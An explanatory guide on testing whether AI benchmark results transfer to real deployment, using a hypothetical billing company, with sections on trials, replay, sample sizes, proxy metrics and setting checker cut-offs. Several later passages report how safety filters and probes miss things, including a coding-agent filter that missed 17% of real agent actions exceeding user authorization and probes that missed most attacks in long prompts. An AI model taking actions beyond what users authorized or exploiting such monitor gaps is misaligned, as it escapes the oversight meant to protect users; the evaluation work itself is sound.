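Most of these trials compare AI with no AI, so they can't show whether a higher-scoring model is worth paying for. To find out, researchers need to randomly assign people to a stronger or a weaker model, preferably without telling them which one they have. This would also avoid METR's recruitment problem, because nobody would have to work without AI.

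The billing company could do this with its own tickets. Its developers would register each ticket before learning which of two unnamed models they would use, and would include some tickets that the older model had failed. The company would record the time spent, the decisions of reviewers other than the author, and any reverts in the following months. It would need a lot of data. Hua estimates that detecting a 3-point change in merge rate from a single upgrade takes 650 to 1,500 developers. Randomizing tickets should require fewer, since each developer would use both models.

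People should judge at least some of the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index badly overestimated how much of two newer models' work people would accept, even though its developers had tuned it to match human verdicts on four earlier models.

Researchers could repeat the Oxford medical advice trial with a current model that scores high on benchmarks and another that scores much lower. Half the participants would describe the scenario in their own words, and half would send the model a complete description written by a doctor. If the stronger model helped only the people with the doctor's description, developers should work on getting models to ask better questions. If its advice was better but helped neither group, the problem would be in how people understand and use the advice.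 If it helped both groups by about as much as its scores predicted, the failure in 2024 would look more like a limitation of the models tested than a general reason to distrust benchmarks.

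## How to test transfer before relying on a benchmark result

A randomized trial is the most direct way to find out whether a benchmark result holds in use, but it can take weeks and exposes people to a system that may be worse. Quicker, less risky tests can rule out many bad choices first. Suppose the billing company from the earlier examples wants to replace its current model with a cheaper one because the two score about the same on HumanEval. After writing down what it needs to know, the company could take these steps in order and stop as soon as it finds that the cheaper model isn't good enough.

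| Step | What it can detect | Main cost | Privacy limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare real instructions with the benchmark | Tasks and features that the benchmark lacks | Staff time for reading and labelling | Staff read customers' text |
| Add production features to benchmark items | Which features break the result | Thousands of model calls | Almost none, since the added text can be invented |
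| Replay logged tasks | Failures on past work | Rebuilding old data, tools and tests | The company needs permission to reuse logs and send them to a new provider |
| Run in shadow mode | Failures on current work, delays and running costs | Paying for two systems at once | A second system processes live customer data |
| Randomize live traffic | Effects on reviewers and users | Weeks of traffic, and harm if the new system is worse | The company has to record what people do with the outputs |

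### Start with the decision

In this example, the cheaper model does about as well as the current one on the benchmark, and the company is deciding whether to switch. It should settle in advance how large a loss it would accept, say 3 percentage points in the share of patches that reviewers merge, and what it will do if the result is unclear.

Teams often collect results without such a plan. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek et al., 2026) found that 17 of 19 people who build products on language models had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. Some results were too vague to act on. A tester called one chatbot patronizing, but the team couldn't tell whether to change its persona, its instructions or the length of its replies. Even with a precise score, it could be hard to tell whether the prompt, the document search, the settings or the model was responsible.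 At one company, nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead them to withdraw the product.

The interviews took place in early 2025 with people recruited partly through professional networks, so 17 out of 19 isn't an estimate for the whole industry. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest a remedy that takes little effort. For each part of the system, the team writes down the most likely failure, how they would notice it, and what they could change in response.

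GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* is a good example of starting with the decision. GitHub scans code for passwords and keys that developers have published by mistake, and it wanted a language model to reduce false alarms. Missing a real key is worse than raising a false alarm, so the team limited how far the share of real keys caught could fall. It chose the version that removed the most false alarms among those that stayed within this limit and were fast, cheap and reliable enough.

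The chosen version cut false alarms by 95% on the offline data while staying within the limit. GitHub treated this as enough evidence to begin an online experiment but gives no results from it, so the reduction has been shown only offline and may not transfer to production.

### Compare real instructions with the benchmark

The company should draw a random sample of recent instructions, including those that led to failed or abandoned work. It can then record each instruction's length, number of rules, references to earlier outputs, roles, metadata and type of task, and do the same for the benchmark. With 300 instructions, an estimate that 20% of them share a feature has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide what to test next.

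Programmers at Meta often used internal names without explaining them, cited earlier code changes by ID, or told their coding assistant to copy a pattern from elsewhere in the codebase. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026) found at least one of these habits in most of the 132 requests reviewed.

The company should remove personal details before staff read the sample, but deleting every identifier would also delete the references it wants to study. It can instead give each ticket its own invented number and use that number wherever the original occurs, so that "the output of BILL-2291-a" still refers to something.

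### Add production features to benchmark items

A difference between the benchmark and real instructions may be harmless. To find out, the company can add features of real instructions to the benchmark items while keeping the requested code and the tests the same. It should add each feature by itself and then in combination with the others, which statisticians call a factorial design. The table uses invented numbers to show how many points the cheaper model trails the current one by.

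| | No reference to an earlier output | Reference to an earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| Few rules | 0 | 1 |
| Many rules | 1 | 9 |

Adding each feature on its own would suggest a combined loss of about 2 points. The actual loss is 9 points, because the cheaper model does badly only when it has to follow many rules and use a reference at the same time.

Testing one change at a time can mislead. *SRAG* (2026) describes a document-search system that used several kinds of metadata. The full system did much better than one without the metadata, but removing any one kind made no significant difference. One likely reason is that the kinds overlapped, so the others made up for the missing one.

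Each added feature doubles the number of versions, so five features need 2⁵ = 32. A well-chosen half of these is enough to estimate the effect of each feature and each pair, provided that combining three or more features adds no further effect. Running two models once on each of HumanEval's 164 problems in all 16 versions would take 5,248 model calls.

GitHub and van der Maden et al. recommend changing one thing at a time, so that a team knows which change made the difference. A factorial design can also separate the effects, because each feature appears both with and without the others. The extra calls it requires are most worthwhile when certain features usually occur together in the sample.

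### Replay logged tasks

Next, the company can replay a random sample of past tickets on both models, with the code and data restored to their state at the time. It should check that the current model does about as well in the replay as it did in production. If it doesn't, the replay software probably differs from the real system. Such differences caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts.

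Past outcomes can be misleading when used as the correct answers in a test. A developer may dismiss a GitHub alert about a leaked key because it is a false alarm, but also because the key has already been replaced or the alert is blocking other work. Likewise, a billing patch that nobody merged may have been correct but no longer needed. A person should therefore check at least the ambiguous cases.

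Privacy rules also limit what a replay can show. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out temporary chats. If people who opt out ask for different things, the results may not apply to them.

### How Meta turns coding sessions into tests

Meta has automated much of this work for one of its coding assistants. Its software, REAP, starts with sessions in which a developer made a single request and the resulting code change passed review and was merged. REAP undoes the change and gives the model being tested the developer's request verbatim. To succeed, the model's patch must pass tests that fail without the original change.

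Most sessions don't make good test items, so REAP filters them. It removes automated messages and any request that mentions the original change by ID, since a model with access to Meta's internal tools could look up the answer. A language model then sorts the remaining requests into 17 types and drops the types that tests can't judge, such as requests to explain code. The same model also reads the candidate tests and discards those unrelated to the changed code.

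REAP then runs each remaining test three times on the code without the change. The first two runs are warm-ups, because tests in Meta's system often fail at first for unrelated reasons. A test qualifies only if the third run fails and the log shows no known technical fault. This removes many false failures, but a test that fails at random could still qualify if it fails on the third run.

The filters seem fairly accurate. Jha and colleagues found that the filters matched the joint verdicts of two researchers on 87 of 100 requests and on 43 of 50 pairings of a test with a code change. Before discussion, the two researchers had agreed with each other on 85% of the requests and 70% of the pairings.

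Harvest is a benchmark of just 132 tasks drawn from tens of thousands of code changes. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about a point of each other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind. Because each score has a standard error of about 4 points, Jha and colleagues sensibly treat the results as evidence of separate tiers and not as a ranking of the top three.

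Harvest also found a result that did not transfer from one harness to another within Meta. Files of advice about the codebase raised the success rate by 6.4 points in a basic harness but gave no benefit in a harness with better tools. A team that had tested only the basic harness might have added the files everywhere, even though they made runs about 32% slower.

The task selection may favour the existing assistant. Every task comes from a session that ended in accepted code, so requests that the assistant handled badly are likely to be missing, even if a better model could have solved them. Half of the tasks also have only one test that fails without the change, so patches that a reviewer would reject could easily pass.

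### Run in shadow mode, then randomize

In shadow mode, the cheaper model receives the same live tickets as the current model, and the company records the cheaper model's patches without using them. This can reveal slow responses, failed searches and unusual tickets that weren't in the logs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests running the same automatic checks, such as whether the output has the right format, offline and in production so that differences are easy to spot.

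The company has to prevent the shadow system from changing real invoices, which may make the system's later steps less realistic. Jha and colleagues point out that the results are also hard to reproduce, because both the model's outputs and the state of the system vary between runs. Since nobody would normally review the shadow patches, the company would have to pay reviewers to judge a random sample.

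For the live comparison, software would randomly assign each new ticket to one of the two models and hide the model's name from reviewers. The comparison also has to measure the right outcome. Johnson and Lee, for example, randomized production instructions in their compression trial but measured similarity instead of correctness.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of such experiments on code suggestions. The researchers set their targets in advance, checked that each group had received its intended share of users, and ran most tests for at least seven days so that the results would depend less on the day of the week. In one experiment, they kept the model the same but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again in another form, and users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. A live result therefore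 applies to the model and the surrounding software together.

People may also change what they ask for when they get a better model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which two models write equally usable routine emails, but one writes more excellent ones and is also much better at difficult emails. Impressed users give the better model harder work, so it succeeds on 72.2% of second requests, compared with 83.3% for the weaker model. A live test that counted only successes would rank the weaker model higher.

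Assigning tickets to models after developers have written them mostly avoids this problem, but it also hides any benefit from developers trying more ambitious work. If the company wants to measure that benefit, it should assign developers to models instead of tickets, and report success separately for easy and hard tickets.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

The company wants to show that the cheaper model isn't much worse, which calls for a non-inferiority test. The test starts from the assumption that the cheaper model is at least 3 points worse, and the company switches only if the data reject this. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, an article on medical trials, argues that this margin should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

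Suppose reviewers merge 90% of patches from either model, so p = 0.9. With n tickets for each model, the standard error of the difference between the two merge rates is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Keeping the chance of wrongly accepting a model that is 3 points worse to 5% requires a result at least 1.645 standard errors above −3 points. For an 80% chance of reaching that mark when the models are equally good, the margin has to be another 0.842 standard errors wide. So 3 points must equal 2.487 standard errors, and

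$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}237$$

The company needs about 1,240 tickets per model, or 2,480 in all. With that many, the cheaper model would pass if its merge rate were no more than about 1 point lower. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would quadruple the number of tickets. (The simple formula is slightly optimistic. For a 5-point margin it gives 445 per group, compared with 457 from the trial-planning program in *artbin*.)

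The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If the cheaper model were 1 point worse, a drop the company would accept, it would have only about a 49% chance of passing. If reviewers merged only 70% of patches, the company would need about 2,890 tickets per model. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* recommends deciding beforehand whether to change the margin if the actual baseline differs from the expected one.

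Assigning developers instead of individual tickets to each model also raises the number of tickets needed, because one developer's tickets tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 tickets per developer and a modest correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes of the same developer's tickets, the company would need 1.95 times as many tickets, or about 2,410 per model.

A replay needs fewer tasks because both models attempt the same ones. If the two models get different results on 10% of tasks, about 690 tasks are enough for the same margin, error rate and power.

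As Gong and colleagues warn, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two systems are equally good. When they tested the system they eventually deployed, the amount of suggested code that users kept for at least 30 seconds fell by 3.25%, which was not significant. But the 95% interval runs from a fall of 8.9% to a rise of 2.4%, so the system would have failed a non-inferiority test with a 3% margin, although they set no such margin.

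Rare failures need much larger samples. If a failure has probability p, setting the chance of seeing none in n tickets, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% gives the rule of three:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system handles 1,000 tickets without exposing a customer's data, the true exposure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tickets without an exposure. In a survey that Gong and colleagues ran, none of 25 users thought suggestions had got worse. Dividing 3 by 25 gives an upper limit of 12%, close to the exact figure of 11.3%. Both figures assume the 25 were typical, but only about one in eight of the people invited replied.

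Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and then correcting for how often they really occur. This can save a lot of work, but only if the team knows which situations are risky.

### Validate a cheaper measure

If the billing company handles 100 tickets a week, its live comparison will take about 25 weeks. It can't run one for every new model or prompt, so it may want a faster proxy measure, such as the share of replayed tickets that pass automated tests.

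Suppose that across seven models, this share has a correlation of 0.75 with the share of patches that reviewers merge. To find the uncertainty, statisticians convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = 0.973, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{7-3}} = 0.5$$

The 95% interval is 0.973 ± 0.98 on the Fisher z scale, or about 0 to 0.96 as a correlation. Seven models are too few to tell whether the proxy is excellent or useless. With 20 models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.46 to 0.90.

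Even if a proxy correlates strongly with the real outcome across models, it may not help the company judge a new prompt. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that the company needs to know whether past changes that improved the proxy also improved the real outcome. It can learn this from a record of comparable changes that it measured on both the proxy and the real outcome.

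Measurement noise makes a proxy look less predictive than it is. In an example from Schultzberg, a proxy truly explains 60% of the variation in live effects, but only 80% of the variation in measured proxy effects and 50% of the variation in measured live effects is real. The proxy would therefore appear to explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 60% = 24%. Since each experiment reports its standard error, an analyst can estimate the noise and subtract it.

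A company can then use the record to set a rule for new changes. In the same example, a company that accepts a 10% risk of error would launch any change that raised the proxy by at least 2.94 points, reject any that lowered it by at least 3.02 points, and test the rest live. About 80% of changes would still need a live test, even with this fairly good proxy.

Using a language model as the judge adds a risk that a larger sample doesn't remove. In Schultzberg's example, the judge recognizes good answers 3 points less often when they come from the new version, which turns a real improvement of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points.

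Real proxies vary widely in how well they predict live results. Schultzberg had a language model rate how informative news headlines were, and compared the ratings with clicks in 183 experiments by the website Upworthy. The ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks, so under the rule every headline went to a live test. In *A/B Agent* (2026), by contrast, a model's overall ratings of proposed product strategies had a correlation of 0.668 with their results in live experiments. Part of the difference may be that informativeness was a poor match for clicks.

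Gong and colleagues tested whether a proxy based on HumanEval predicted how much suggested code users kept in live experiments. They removed several lines of code from HumanEval's solutions and scored each candidate model on filling the gap. The rank correlations between these scores and the amount of code kept were between 0.07 and 0.36. A measure built from past user reactions to suggestions did better at predicting how many suggestions users would dismiss. Higher scores went with fewer dismissals, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.45 in two rounds of development. With at most ten experiments in each round, none of these correlations was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. HumanEval might still be useful for finding models that can't complete code at all, but these results give little reason to use it for choosing between good candidates.

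A company with a long record of experiments can also combine several weak proxies into a better one, as *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) proposes. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes using the true outcome alongside the proxy, and giving the proxy more weight the better it has predicted that outcome in the past.

A company that launches changes based on a proxy alone doesn't learn whether those changes helped. Schultzberg therefore recommends testing a random share of them in live experiments.

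### Are local tests good enough?

A company's own tests are usually small, go out of date quickly, and let people who want a particular result choose the tasks. Public benchmarks share most of these serious weaknesses. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, compared with Harvest's 132, and models may have seen its answers during training.

A small test can be more useful if its tasks are chosen carefully. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) found that only 22 of the 113 tasks in a coding benchmark called DeepSWE reliably tracked the full score when run once. Using a small set of informative tasks, Conn ran 13 evaluations of a coding agent for a total of $27.86. The version he adopted cost 58.1% less to run than the original, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It also scored about 6 points higher, but the test was too small to show whether the improvement was real. Small tests can therefore detect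 large effects, but detecting small ones requires something closer to the 1,240 tickets per model.

Conn also insists on running the baseline in the developer's own harness. On another benchmark, switching harnesses changed GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points, more than the loss the billing company will accept. A larger public benchmark would give a more precise score, but not for the developer's harness.

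Benchmarks also go out of date, which is harder to fix. Some of Meta's internal tools expire within 30 days to a year, so old tasks stop working and the company has to rebuild Harvest regularly. Scores from two versions can be compared only if some tasks appear in both. The billing company would also have to retest as its tickets and models change.

To limit bias, the company should choose tasks at random before anyone sees the results and keep some that nobody uses for tuning. The system that scores best in a comparison also tends to look better than it is. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their final system from the same experiments they report, which can exaggerate its benefits. Testing the chosen system in a new experiment would give a fairer estimate.

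Some decisions don't justify all this work. If mistakes would do little harm and the company can easily switch back, it could replay 50 tickets and then try the new model on a small share of live traffic. By the rule of three, 50 replays without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 6%, so they would prove little about rare errors. For patches that change customers' invoices, the company has good reason to test more before it switches.

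## How to set and maintain a threshold for a deployment

Once the billing company has chosen a model, it may want to stop reviewing every patch. Suppose it adds an automated checker that scores each patch from 0 to 1, with higher scores for patches more likely to be bad. Patches that score above a cut-off go to a reviewer, and the rest go straight into the billing system. A benchmark could correctly show which of two checkers is better and still suggest a cut-off that works badly here, because the right cut-off also depends on how common bad patches are, how serious each kind of error is, and what the company's patches look like.

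### Why cut-offs transfer worse than rankings

Suppose that at the developer's recommended cut-off, the checker catches 95% of bad patches and raises false alarms on 2% of good ones. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the base rate, meaning the share of all patches that are bad. Precision, here the share of alarms that are right, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

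If a checker catches 95% of bad patches and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, about 98% of its alarms are correct on a benchmark where half the patches are bad. With the same rates in production, where one patch in a thousand might be bad, only about 4.5% are correct. Among 100,000 production patches, the checker would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and also flag 1,998 good ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% with no loss of detection. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms, but it also lets more bad patches through.

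The ranking of two checkers survives this change, as the same formula shows when rearranged:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

A lower base rate shrinks the right-hand side by the same factor for every checker, so the checker with the higher d/f keeps the higher precision. In *HALLMARK* (2026), tools that look for made-up citations kept nearly the same order by precision as the base rate varied from 1% to 5%, but at 2% the best independent tool had a precision of only about 16%.

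Costs can change the right cut-off even if the traffic stays the same. If a review costs $10 and a bad patch that gets through costs $1,000, the company should review any patch with more than a 1% chance of being bad. If the bad patch costs only $100, it should review those above 10%.

The form of the inputs matters too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes (small classifiers that use a model's internal activations) for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of its error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They set the thresholds using only short prompts, then tested the probes on both short prompts and prompts of up to about a million tokens.

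| Error rate (%) | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 1.1 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |

All four designs looked usable on short prompts. On long ones, the probes that averaged scores missed nearly every attack, probably because a short harmful request barely changes the average over a long text. The probe that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged too many harmless prompts, since a million tokens offer many more chances of a high score than a few thousand. Kramár and colleagues selected the design in the last row for further work. These results don't show whether a separate cut-off for long prompts would have made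 the other designs usable.

### Choosing a cut-off with conformal risk control

The company can calculate a cut-off from its own labelled cases instead of borrowing one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this that works with any checker, even one whose scores are poor.

The company first defines a loss for each bad patch, which is 1 if the checker lets the patch through and 0 if it sends the patch to a reviewer. It then sets a limit α on the expected loss, say 5%. Next it collects n bad patches that reviewers have identified, runs the checker on them, and calculates the average loss R̂ at each possible cut-off. It uses the highest cut-off that satisfies

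$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

B is the largest possible loss, here 1. The second term counts the next, unseen patch as a miss, so that the company doesn't rely too heavily on a small sample. If the checker misses k of the n patches, the inequality becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. Here is an invented example with 99 bad patches.

| Cut-off | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
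| Bad patches missed | 11 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| (k + 1)/(n + 1) | 12% | 8% | 5% | 3% |

The company would choose a cut-off of 0.4. With 99 labelled cases the method allows 4 misses, or 4.0%, and with 999 it allows 49, or 4.9%. With fewer than 19 cases, no cut-off can meet a 5% limit even if the checker misses nothing, so the company would have to review every patch.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled patches and the next bad patch are exchangeable, meaning any order of them would have been equally likely. A random sample from the same unchanging stream meets this condition. When it holds, the method is accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to finding growths in medical images, with 1,000 labelled images and a 10% limit on the share of each growth missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%.

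The limit applies to the average miss rate over many possible labelled samples, so the miss rate at the company's own cut-off may exceed it. If scores vary continuously, a cut-off chosen from 99 cases has about a 44% chance of a true miss rate above 5%. The standard deviation of the true miss rate is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 cases and 0.7 with 999.

The company has to label more patches when failures are rarer. To find 99 bad patches, it needs to label about 990 if 10% are bad, but about 99,000 if 0.1% are bad. Averaging the loss over all patches instead of only the bad ones wouldn't solve this. If 0.1% of patches are bad, a checker that never flagged anything would have an average loss of 0.1%, well within the 5% limit.

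### When more caution can increase the loss

Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the system gets more cautious. Missed bad patches meet this requirement, because lowering the cut-off can't add a miss. If the method chooses a slightly lower cut-off than necessary, the company reviews more patches but doesn't miss any additional bad ones.

The share of alarms that are wrong can go up or down as the cut-off changes, so the method might choose a cut-off that looked good by luck. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user sets. One way to restore the guarantee is to replace the loss at each cut-off with the worst loss at that cut-off or any more cautious one, but the cut-off chosen may then be too cautious to be useful. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that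 the guarantee depends on stability, which means roughly that one additional case can't change the outcome much. Using a loss that only moves in one direction as the cut-off changes is one way to ensure this.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed a method that doesn't need such a loss. The company starts by assuming that every candidate cut-off is unsafe. For each one, it calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a loss this low if the true loss were at the limit. It accepts the cut-offs whose p-values are small enough after correcting for the number tested. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted cut-off is within the limit, so the company can choose the cheapest. If none passes, the company has no cut-off it can accept.

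The simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidates. To avoid this reduction, the company can test the candidates in a fixed order, most promising first, and stop at the first failure. It must choose the order without looking at the labelled data. The table compares the number of misses allowed at a 5% limit. For Learn then Test, it uses an exact binomial test, a fixed order and δ = 10%.

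| Labelled bad patches | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 999 | 49 | 40 |

Learn then Test is stricter because it limits the true loss of the chosen cut-off with 90% confidence, instead of limiting the average loss over many samples. The stricter limit is probably worth the extra reviews for patches that change customers' invoices.

Setting a prompt-compression threshold also requires this method, because a patch may pass its tests with 60% of the prompt and fail with 70%. In Johnson and Lee's trial, the cost fell and then rose again as prompts got shorter. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for language models used as graders. Its method limits the error rate among the verdicts a grader gives, and passes a case to a person if the grader is still uncertain after searching the web.

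### Cut-offs checked on production traffic

Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, compare a grader's alerts on a benchmark and in production at the US retailer Target. The grader, OpenAI's o3, scores product recommendations from 1 to 10 and raises an alert for scores of 3 or less. On the labelled benchmark, the grader flagged 20.3% of recommendations, including 58.4% of the bad ones and 11.7% of the good ones. In a production run of 1,773 recommendations, it flagged 28.4%.

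Nesen and colleagues attribute the increase to wider product coverage, more items that are rarely viewed, and different candidate products. A different mix of recommendation types doesn't explain it, because the production rate is still about 28% when the three types are given equal weight, roughly as on the benchmark.

The alert rate doesn't show whether the cut-off still works. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 36% of the production recommendations were bad, twice the benchmark's share, and about 74% of the alerts were right, compared with 53% on the benchmark. If the share of bad recommendations stayed the same and false alarms increased, only about 38% of the alerts were right. Nesen and colleagues don't report human labels for the production run, so either explanation could be correct.

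They also tried the cut-off of 3 on 466 labelled search results, changing only the task description in the prompt. The F1 score was 0.831, close to the 0.836 from the best cut-off for search. Precision was 76%, but high precision was easier to reach because 39.9% of these results were bad. The figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 19%, higher than on recommendations. If the share of bad results had matched the benchmark's share of bad recommendations, precision would have been about 52%. The cut-off transferred in the sense that another one would have done little better, but the workload and reliability of its alerts changed.

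At MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, false alarms overwhelmed the staff who reviewed them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated graders flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations over six months, or 5.6%. A second model did not confirm 94% of the flags. If the second model was right, only about 0.3% of evaluations were genuine failures, so false alarms far outnumbered them even at a modest false-alarm rate.

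The team narrowed the graders' definitions of failure, changed some of the models, and often required several runs of the same grader to agree before raising a flag. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, 24 of 4,002 flags were correct before these changes and 43 of 88 were correct after. The graders still caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures. But the team had tuned the graders on the same 2,482 cases, and hasn't reported the graders' precision in production since the changes.

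Synthetic cases can also make a filter look safer than it is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that decides whether a coding agent may act without asking the user. The filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. With so few real cases, the 95% interval for the 17% figure runs from about 9% to 30%. Part of the difference may come from the type of action, since the real cases often depended on whether the user had consented.

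The filter has a fast first stage that blocks too readily and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions but missed only 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar two-stage filter for harmful requests. That filter refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas its first version had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Refusal rates show how much a filter inconveniences ordinary users, but a company needs separate tests to find out what the filter misses.

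### What can invalidate a cut-off

Upgrading the checker's model can make a cut-off useless. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade cut the pass rate on factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers being graded had not become less accurate. Different models also use the same scale differently, so the best cut-off varies. On Target's benchmark, it was 3 for o3, 2 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 5 for the older Mixtral 8×7B.

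Editing the checker's system prompt can have the same effect. When Nesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt they had adjusted for o3, its AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.528, barely better than guessing. The company would then need a different prompt, because no cut-off can separate good cases from bad ones when their scores are nearly the same.

Traffic can change even if the checker doesn't, for example when the billing company adds a product or switches to a new coding model. Suppose the checker misses 5% of familiar bad patches, but a tenth of bad patches are now a new kind that it always misses. The overall miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%.

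To tell these causes apart, the company can keep a fixed set of labelled patches and rescore it regularly. If those scores change, the checker or its prompt has changed. If they stay the same but the share of patches flagged in production changes, the patches have probably changed.

The company should also run the fixed set before releasing any planned change. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes software that compares each changed prompt with the current version and blocks the release if results fall too far. When Maiorano removed key safety rules from prompts for handling support tickets, the share of answers that followed company policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points on two datasets, and the software blocked both versions. These edits were drastic, so the test doesn't show whether the software would catch a subtle one.

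### Monitoring and recalibration

Numerical triggers make it clear when someone has to act. Target's system runs every four hours and compares each run with the previous seven days. It sends a warning if the average score falls by 1.5 points or the alert rate rises by 15 percentage points, and a critical alert at 2.5 points or 25 percentage points. To catch slow changes, it also compares the last seven days with the last 30 and warns at 1 point or 10 percentage points. Nesen and colleagues chose these values by judgement and haven't yet measured how quickly they detect problems or how often they raise false alarms. The 8-point difference between the benchmark and production would not have triggered any of these alerts.

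Monitoring the whole distribution of scores can reveal changes that an average hides. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used the statistic

$$D = \sup_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, so D is the largest gap between recent and reference scores at any point on the scale. The monitor detected 86.8% of artificial changes in traffic, on average about 40 prompts after they began. Most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which should be fairly easy to detect. On mixed production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong reset the monitor's own alarm threshold using representative traffic.

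Monitoring a checker's scores cannot replace human labels, because the checker could become less accurate without any change in its scores. The company should have people label a random sample every month, including patches that the checker passed, so that it learns about bad patches the checker missed. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a deployed grader of database queries that, without such checks, agreed with people barely more often than chance would predict. The paper recommends regularly recalibrating graders against human labels from the same field.

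After a trigger, the company should label fresh cases and choose the cut-off again. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe reusing old cases, with more weight on the kinds that have become more common. Estimating those weights failed for three of the four safety classifiers Leong tested, because the estimation software separated old prompts from new ones perfectly and so gave every old case the same minimal weight. Simplifying the data first helped with one type of change.

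A safety margin gives the company some protection between recalibrations. If it can accept a 5% miss rate but expects up to 2% of bad patches to be of new kinds that the checker always misses, it should calibrate for a limit x where

$$0.98x + 0.02 = 0.05$$

This gives about 3%, so with 99 labelled bad patches the company would allow two misses instead of four. No margin would be large enough for the earlier example, in which new kinds made up 10% of bad patches.

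For larger changes, the company needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the threshold. It could send every patch to a reviewer until it has recalibrated, or go back to using whole prompts if the threshold controls compression. Claude Code's filter stops the agent and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and ends the session if no user is available.

The fallback should also cover a checker that returns nothing. Leong found that when o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 16 tokens for reasoning and a reply, none gave a valid score in 100 attempts. Software that treats an empty reply as a default score could let every patch through without triggering an alarm. The billing company should therefore send any patch without a valid score to a reviewer.
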